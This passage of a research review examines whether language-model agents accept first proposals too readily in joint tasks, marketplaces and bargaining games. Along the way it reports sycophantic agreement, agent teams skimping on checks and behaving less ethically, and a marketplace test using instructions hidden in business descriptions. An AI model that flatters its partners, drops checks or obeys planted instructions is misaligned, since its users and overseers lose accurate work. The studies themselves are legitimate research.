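A strong leader therefore seems to help mainly by describing the maze in a better way, which affects understanding rather than agreement to a proposal. Davidson and colleagues counted disagreements, but their scores don't show how often a partner accepted the first move suggested. The model o3 did worse when it went second, even though it could veto any move. This suggests that it let some bad moves through, though it may also have misunderstood them.

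### Refusing good proposals

Models can also be too reluctant to accept a proposal. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied joint decisions in which each agent had only part of the information. In one task, two agents chose a dinner menu, each knowing about some of the ingredients and what the guests liked. In another, a leader and two workers divided up jobs, and the leader made the final decision. On each turn, for up to six rounds, an agent had to accept or reject its partner's latest proposal.

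Wang and colleagues report only the quality of the final decisions, although that design could also have shown how often agents accept a first proposal, and how soon. In the menu task, pairs of GPT-5.1 agents earned 96% of the best possible reward when they had numerical scores for the guests' preferences. They earned 56% when they had to work from descriptions of the guests, compared with 91% for a single agent with all the information. The lower score isn't evidence of hasty agreement, because a pair that never agreed would score zero, the same as a pair that agreed on an impossible menu.

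In some runs, the agents could use a solver that calculated the best plan from their current beliefs. On the job task, the solver's last plan would have earned GPT-5.1 teams an average of 97% of the best reward. They never adopted it exactly, and earned 76%. In one example, the three agents could see 63, 74 and 204 units of ingredients, 341 in total. The workers each mistook their own share for the total and objected that the solver's plan used too much. The leader gave way and chose a smaller plan. These agents weren't taking the first good proposal they saw, though the leader quickly accepted the workers' objections.

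Acceptance rates also vary a lot between models. In *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents make different shapes and trade them to complete their orders. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 agents accepted 14% of all trade offers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents accepted 37%. Instructions based partly on Clark's idea of common ground raised these figures to 18% and 67%.

The trading task also roughly tests the third mark, whether acceptance depends on the effort of continuing. Limiting the agents' messages made further bargaining harder, but acceptance rates hardly changed with ordinary instructions (12% and 36%). With the common-ground instructions, they rose a little under the same limit, to 22% and 78%. These rates cover all offers, not just first ones, and the games contained few trades, so the rise could be due to chance.

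### Rejection, repetition and compromise

In *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game*, Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller (2025) had pairs of GPT-4o agents plan a route through a six-room house. They had to visit every room once and return to the start. Each agent collected its own coins in the hallways and could see only its own amounts. The aim was to maximize their combined total.

Outright rejections made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions. Those actions also included questions, statements and updates to the route, so the figure isn't the share of proposals they rejected. An agent could also suggest a different room without formally rejecting the first. Jeknić and colleagues didn't report how often agents accepted a first proposal.

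One agent noted that its partner's suggestion would earn the pair 9 coins and that its own best path could earn 11, but it agreed to the suggestion because that suited the partner better. This isn't satisficing, since Simon's house seller would presumably have taken the larger of two such offers.

In *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026), pairs of GPT-4o agents attempted four kinds of puzzle, including a grid on which one agent could place only Xs and the other only Os, and solved 60.5% of them. The researchers describe the agents as excessively compliant and prone to repeating an approach that had already failed. They based this on having GPT-4o list the errors in each conversation, and didn't measure whether agents accepted first proposals. Repeating a failed approach isn't satisficing either. Instructions aimed at each type of error raised the success rate to 70.5%.

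Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied pairs who never made proposals. Two partners each chose one of nine locations, where a higher number meant a larger reward but a greater risk from a predator. The pair then went to the midpoint and shared the result. Agents based on Llama-3.3-70B moved towards their partners' choices, as 764 people had done in the same task. But people moved further when the gap between their choices was larger, and they also responded to their partner's last move. The agents responded only weakly to the gap and showed no detectable response to their partner's last move.

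This is relevant to the fourth mark, whether people or models consider the burden on their partner. Okada and colleagues estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's outcome. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for the agents, and 42% of the agents gave it zero or negative weight. Two agents can therefore end up in the middle without giving much weight to each other's outcomes. However, the researchers gave the agents personalities that favoured or avoided risk, which may have made them less flexible.

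### Explanations other than satisficing

The first alternative explanation is sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with or please whoever a model is talking to. Jeknić and colleagues attribute the lack of rejections to it, and it fits the agent that gave up two coins well. It doesn't fit GPT-5.1's refusal to use the solver's plans or GPT-5.5's refusals of most trades, though models might defer more to a conversation partner than to a solver. An experimenter could test this by showing a model the same proposal but attributing it to its partner, to a program or to the model itself. A sycophantic model would accept more bad proposals when they were attributed to its partner, while a satisficer would apply the same standard each time.

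Early text might also have too much influence on what a model writes later. In the resource game, pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents with compatible goals repeated 31 of 51 poor plans when both agents remembered earlier rounds. When one agent's memory was wiped each round, pairs repeated only 5 of 24, and they reached the best plan in 50% of rounds rather than 38%. In the maze task, o3 partly copied the style of a weaker partner that spoke first. But wiping an agent's memory removes its knowledge of what worked as well as the earlier text. A satisficer needs that knowledge to repeat a satisfactory plan, so satisficing could also explain the drop in repeated plans.

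Putting a bad option first would be a useful test here too. If early text were the cause, the final plan would shift towards the bad proposal even after the model had rejected it. The experimenter could also give the model a one-line summary of the last round instead of the full conversation. A satisficer would still repeat a good plan, but the original wording should influence the model less.

A third possibility is that a model accepts a plan because it can't find a better one. In the house game, when GPT-4o played with copies of itself, more than 95% of its suggestions added a single room, although there were only 60 different round trips to compare. This pattern may have come from the example in the prompt, which also added one room at a time. When Jeknić and colleagues added a solver to one version of their agent, the share of games with the best route rose from 17% to 45%. The solver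 had to build on the rooms the pair had already agreed on, so an early mistake could still rule out the best route.

Weak search is a less convincing explanation in the resource game because every model could solve the scenarios alone. But a puzzle may be easier to solve with all the facts laid out than during a negotiation. Researchers could separate weak search from satisficing by letting agents consult a solver for a small fee. A satisficer would pay after a poor proposal but not after a good enough one. An agent that wanted the best plan but couldn't find it would pay in both cases if the likely improvement was worth the fee.

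Finally, agents may check less when they think someone else will. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) traces much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, which social psychologists have studied in bystanders who fail to help. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Asking agents to criticise each other's work didn't reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did.

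Those experiments concern harmful behaviour, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to poor plans. In the job task, several agents sometimes checked plans better than one did. A single GLM-4.7 agent with all the information earned 59% of the best reward, while a team whose members each had all the information earned 80%. In one case, a lone agent worked out that a worker had no time for a job but assigned it to that worker anyway. In the team version of that task, the worker refused a plan that exceeded its limits.

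A test for reduced checking would keep the proposal the same and change who is responsible for checking it. Suppose a model accepts a flawed plan when it believes its partner will check the plan, but finds the flaw when told that it alone must approve the plan. The model may have had the same standard for a good plan both times, but accepted the plan the first time because it hadn't checked whether the plan met that standard.

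## Whether models take the first offer in markets and bargaining

A buyer wants a low price and a seller wants a high one, so they don't share a goal as Ann and Burton did when they built the TV stand. They still have to understand each other's offers, and a sale is a joint commitment in Clark's sense. But an agent that accepted a poor price to spare the seller another message would let its own customer down. The fourth mark of satisficing, which concerns the partner's effort, is therefore undesirable here. The other three still apply, as they did to Simon's house seller. Markets can show whether models satisfice, but they provide little evidence about collaborative effort.

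### A marketplace run by agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which language models did both the buying and the selling. Each customer had an assistant agent, and each business, either a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, had a service agent. A purchase went like this:

1. The assistant searches and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions.
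2. It messages the ones it is interested in, for example to ask about parking.
3. A business replies with a message or an order proposal, which lists items and prices.
4. The assistant checks for new messages and accepts a proposal by paying.

Customers wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored each purchase as:

utility = V × F − P

P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every need and 0 if anything is missing. V is the value of meeting the need, set at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a complete order at $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22, while the same order from a restaurant without the required parking scores −18. The assistants had instructions to meet every need at the lowest price, and they knew the average price. The formula subtracts nothing for time or messages, so waiting for another proposal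 did not itself lower the score.

Across models, the assistants chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme. When hiring contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The ratio compares first proposals with third ones, and for GPT-4.1 with contractors it was only 4.5. The ratio doesn't measure how much better a late proposal would have to be to win.

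General gullibility is unlikely to explain why models take the first proposal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two models most inclined to do so, yet it was almost unaffected by every manipulation tested, including fake awards and instructions hidden in business descriptions.

### A standard, or whatever comes first?

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents were satisficing with the first acceptable offer. Varying the quality of the first offer would test this:

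| First offer | Satisficer | Agent that always takes the first | Maximiser, if waiting is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| lacks something the customer needs | rejects it | takes it | rejects it |
| good enough, but a cheaper one is coming | takes it | takes it | waits |
| the same as later offers | takes it | takes it | has no reason to prefer any of them |

The researchers tested the effect of list position with three identical businesses, and they don't describe a test in which the first proposal to arrive was worse than the others. Their result shows that the agents weren't comparing offers as instructed, but it doesn't show whether they accepted the first offer that was good enough or simply preferred whichever arrived first.

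Other results from the marketplace suggest that quality did affect the agents' choices at some point. For each customer, about three businesses had the right items on the menu, but only some of these had the required features. When given the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score and beat a baseline that picked at random among businesses meeting every need. Agents that bought from whichever business replied first, whatever it offered, should have done much worse.

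The assistant may have made its selection before any proposal arrived, though. It could ask three restaurants about parking and prices, then request a proposal only from the best one. Accepting the first proposal would then be reasonable, because the assistant had already compared the restaurants.

Longer lists of search results made the outcomes worse. In the larger restaurant market, with 100 customers and 300 businesses, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total utility by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft, where most of the researchers work, reports that utility with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 to 600.

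The researchers hypothesize that assistants with more search results talk to more unsuitable businesses, so the first proposal is more likely to be bad. If so, the models accepted worse first offers, which would be evidence against their having a standard for "good enough". But GPT-4o, which always took the first proposal in some conditions, had the smallest drop in outcomes when the lists were longer. Most models also contacted only a small share of the businesses, however many they saw, so they may have picked the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, and this didn't improve its outcomes.

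### Arrival order and list position

Being first to reply is different from being first on a list, because a model that has received only one proposal must decide whether to wait for others that may never come. A model reading a list can compare all the options at once. In the marketplace, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the search results. The small Qwen3-4B chose the third-listed restaurant 57% of the time and the third-listed contractor 67% of the time, when chance would give 33%.

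Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, tested how list position affects choices between options that differ. In the main tests, 28 models chose between two New York hotels with different prices, ratings and features, then chose again with the order reversed. A model that considered only the hotels would pick the first-listed one half the time. Five models picked the first-listed hotel between 88% and 100% of the time. All five were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

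These five models' choices fit a pure preference for the first option rather than satisficing, since a satisficer would have rejected some of the hotels. The other 23 models responded to the hotels' attributes, though one still picked the first-listed hotel 81% of the time. GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive to price. Stronger models may still favour the first option in other tasks. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how marketing affects AI shoppers, reports a strong bias towards options that come first.

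Kireyev treats the marketplace's first-proposal effect as like a preference for the first item on a list. The marketplace results suggest that a model can have one without the other, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference on lists but an extreme one for early replies. Tests with every hotel visible also can't show whether newer models still take the first proposal to arrive.

### Settling for the second-best buyer

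Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, come closer to testing quality. A model sold one product to one of three buyers, whose secret budgets were about 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price. All three opened with bids of 25–30% of the list price, so the seller could learn little about their budgets from the opening bids. The seller could send seven messages, with no more than three to any one buyer.

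Most models avoided the poorest buyer but often sold to the second-richest. DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning made 62% of its deals with the second-richest buyer and 36% with the richest. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning contacted nearly all the buyers but made only 38% of its deals with the richest.

That resembles satisficing, because the models rejected bad options and settled for a decent one. But their standard may have been very low. One product had a list price of $34.99 and cost the seller $18.75, so the poorest buyer, with a budget of $17.64, couldn't cover the seller's cost. A model could avoid that buyer just by following the instruction never to sell at a loss. On the same product, an untrained Qwen3 model contacted one buyer, accepted $19.00 and made 25 cents, though another buyer had a budget of $40.11.

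The sellers also couldn't see the buyers' budgets, so they could fail to discover that a buyer would pay more, which is a different mistake from turning down a better offer. GPT-5.1's results look more like a failure to discover this, since it talked to almost everyone and still couldn't reliably identify the richest buyer.

### Holding out against one partner

Models behave differently when they have only one partner to bargain with. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated supply contracts. The seller made a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The two took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and earned nothing if they didn't agree.

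Delay had a price. A profit agreed in round *t* was multiplied by δ^(*t* − 1), where δ is a number below 1 that represents patience. With δ at 0.9, an agent that agrees in the third round keeps 81% of its profit. With δ at 0.4, it keeps 16%. The table compares models that negotiated with copies of themselves against a mathematical benchmark for rational bargainers:

| Negotiators | Agreed | Average rounds | Share of possible value, before delay | After delay | Contracts that lost one side money |
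|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongest models | 100% | 3.25 | 99% | 65% | 0% |
| middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96% | 68% | 0.6% |
| weakest models | 97% | 2.75 | 91% | 65% | 19% |
| rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96% | – |

The models agreed 98.9% of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds. The benchmark takes one round when the buyer goes first and an average of 1.5 when the seller does. It is quick because the first proposer works out an offer that the other side would only just prefer to waiting, so a perfectly rational seller accepts the buyer's first offer. The models lost value in this game by not accepting first offers more often, so taking the first offer isn't a mistake in itself.

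The weakest models were slightly quicker, but nearly a fifth of their contracts lost money for one side, despite instructions to reject such deals. Most of these errors came from buyers that overestimated their revenue. An agent with a reasonable standard can still accept a bad offer if it miscalculates what the offer is worth.

These negotiations provide better evidence on the third mark, the cost of continuing, than the shared tasks did. Agreement took 4.02 rounds when Liang and Xu removed the cost of delay, 3.39 when both sides were patient, and 2.63 when delay was very expensive for the buyer. The adjustment was modest, given that an impatient buyer lost 60% of its remaining profit each round. The negotiations could also have been shorter because agents made better offers sooner, without anyone accepting less.

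The lost value comes partly from the scoring. A round between two models takes seconds, so few real companies would lose a tenth of their profit by waiting for one. Liang and Xu describe the deduction as a stress test. Delay can also benefit whoever causes it. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out longer than GPT-5-mini did when the roles were reversed, and it made an average profit of $931, compared with $680. The seller's interests differed from the pair's, because it had a reason to use up rounds that reduced their combined profit.

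*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), which studied agents trading with each other in a market, also found differences between providers. Large Gemini models took profitable trades more readily and accepted smaller profits, while large GPT models held out for more. The first offer also influenced the other side's opening offers, which clustered around it.

### Offers that are easy to accept

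How quickly agents accept an offer also depends on how generous it is. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each player proposed three trades, which the other two could accept or refuse. Each group contained only people or only one kind of program.

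With three colours of chip, GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the highest possible gain and people achieved 59%. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, while the models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other models usually accepted. The statistical program asked for more than it offered, and others often refused its trades, but it still did best, with 74–80% of the possible gain across the three versions of the game.

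These models are from 2024, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison still shows why an acceptance rate is hard to interpret. If a partner offers five chips for one, accepting immediately may be the best move. The program that did best also accepted any trade that left it better off, which is about the lowest standard an agent can have. This worked because the game continued after each trade, leaving more chances to gain.

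An early trade could still prevent a better one. In one game, a player traded nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, which would have been worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this forced regret, and it happened a lot with GPT-4o because the model tended to commit its chips early.

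### Why the results differ

| Study | Other options | Cost of waiting | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | arrive one at a time | none in the score | mostly took the first proposal |
| Kireyev | all visible | none | most compared them; five small models took the first listed |
| Liu and colleagues | visible bids, hidden budgets | uses up a limited supply of messages | often settled for the second-richest buyer |
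| Liang and Xu | only a counteroffer from the same partner | profit shrinks each round | took about three rounds |
| Qian and colleagues | later trades, not yet known | no direct cost, but few turns | made generous offers and usually accepted them |

The biggest contrast is that agents settled quickly in the marketplace, where waiting carried no penalty, but waited in the supply negotiations, where the penalty was high. The penalty for waiting can't explain this, because agents who were weighing it would have done the reverse.

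The quality of the first offers is a more likely reason. A restaurant's first proposal was usually an ordinary menu price, and a complete order at the average price left the customer much better off. In the supply negotiations, the opening offer came from a negotiator trying to keep most of the profit. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82–92% of the value in its first offers to other companies' models. A satisficer with the same standard in both settings would accept the restaurant's proposal and reject the supply negotiator's opening offer.

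Refusing an offer also has different consequences in the two settings. In two-party bargaining, an agent that refuses makes a counteroffer and gets a reply. In the marketplace, paying completes the task, while an agent that doesn't pay has to check its messages again and may find nothing. A model with a trained tendency to finish tasks could therefore accept quickly in the marketplace but hold out in bargaining. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give the marketplace agents a first proposal well above the average price, or tell them that two more proposals were certain to arrive.

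### Getting agents to wait

The simplest fix is to make the agent collect several offers before it can pay. If offers are again equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, the first is worth 0.5 on average and the best of three is worth 0.75. Waiting for two more offers is therefore worthwhile if each wait reduces the final value by less than 0.125. Going from three offers to five adds only another 0.083, so a small number of offers gives most of the benefit.

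A marketplace could hold proposals until a deadline and then deliver them together in random order, so businesses would gain nothing by replying a second earlier. Bansal and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but their list results give some reason to think it would help. Models would see the proposals as a list, and the stronger models handled list position well. The rule would help less with a model that strongly favors the first item. The researchers suggest that agents should assist people with important purchases and leave the decision to them.

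Telling a model how much waiting reduces its reward may also help. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes a puzzle in which one of several boxes contains a prize. An agent can guess now or check a box first, which multiplies its reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The best rule is to guess once the chance of being right is above γ, so at γ = 0.9 an agent should keep checking until it is more than 90% sure. Even small models could reason about this trade-off in the puzzle, but models struggled with it in realistic tasks unless they had extra help.

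The strongest evidence for a fix comes from training. Liu and colleagues rewarded a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters according to its profit:

reward = (price − cost) ÷ (list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1

The model got 0 for no deal and −1 for breaking a rule, such as selling at a loss. It first learned not to sell below cost, then learned to close more deals by talking to fewer buyers. Later, it began to approach more buyers, hold firm at the list price and see who would raise their bid. On new products, it made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer, up from 57% before training. Its average reward on these products was 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning.

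Early acceptance might arise from learning that a deal is better than no deal. In the middle stage, when the model was mainly learning this, it became less likely to look for alternatives. Liu and colleagues attribute a similar agreeableness in ordinary chat models to training that rewards politeness and cooperation, though they didn't test this directly.

The trained model's advantage was smaller in a less controlled market with five buyers who could open with any bid. It sold to the richest buyer in 71% of its deals, but GPT-5.1 without reasoning did so in 69% while contacting only 1.1 buyers on average. The richest buyer made the highest opening bid 64% of the time, so going straight to the highest bidder was a sensible shortcut. The trained model still earned more because it held out for higher prices, but it ended 29% of its negotiations without a sale, compared with 8% for GPT-5.1.
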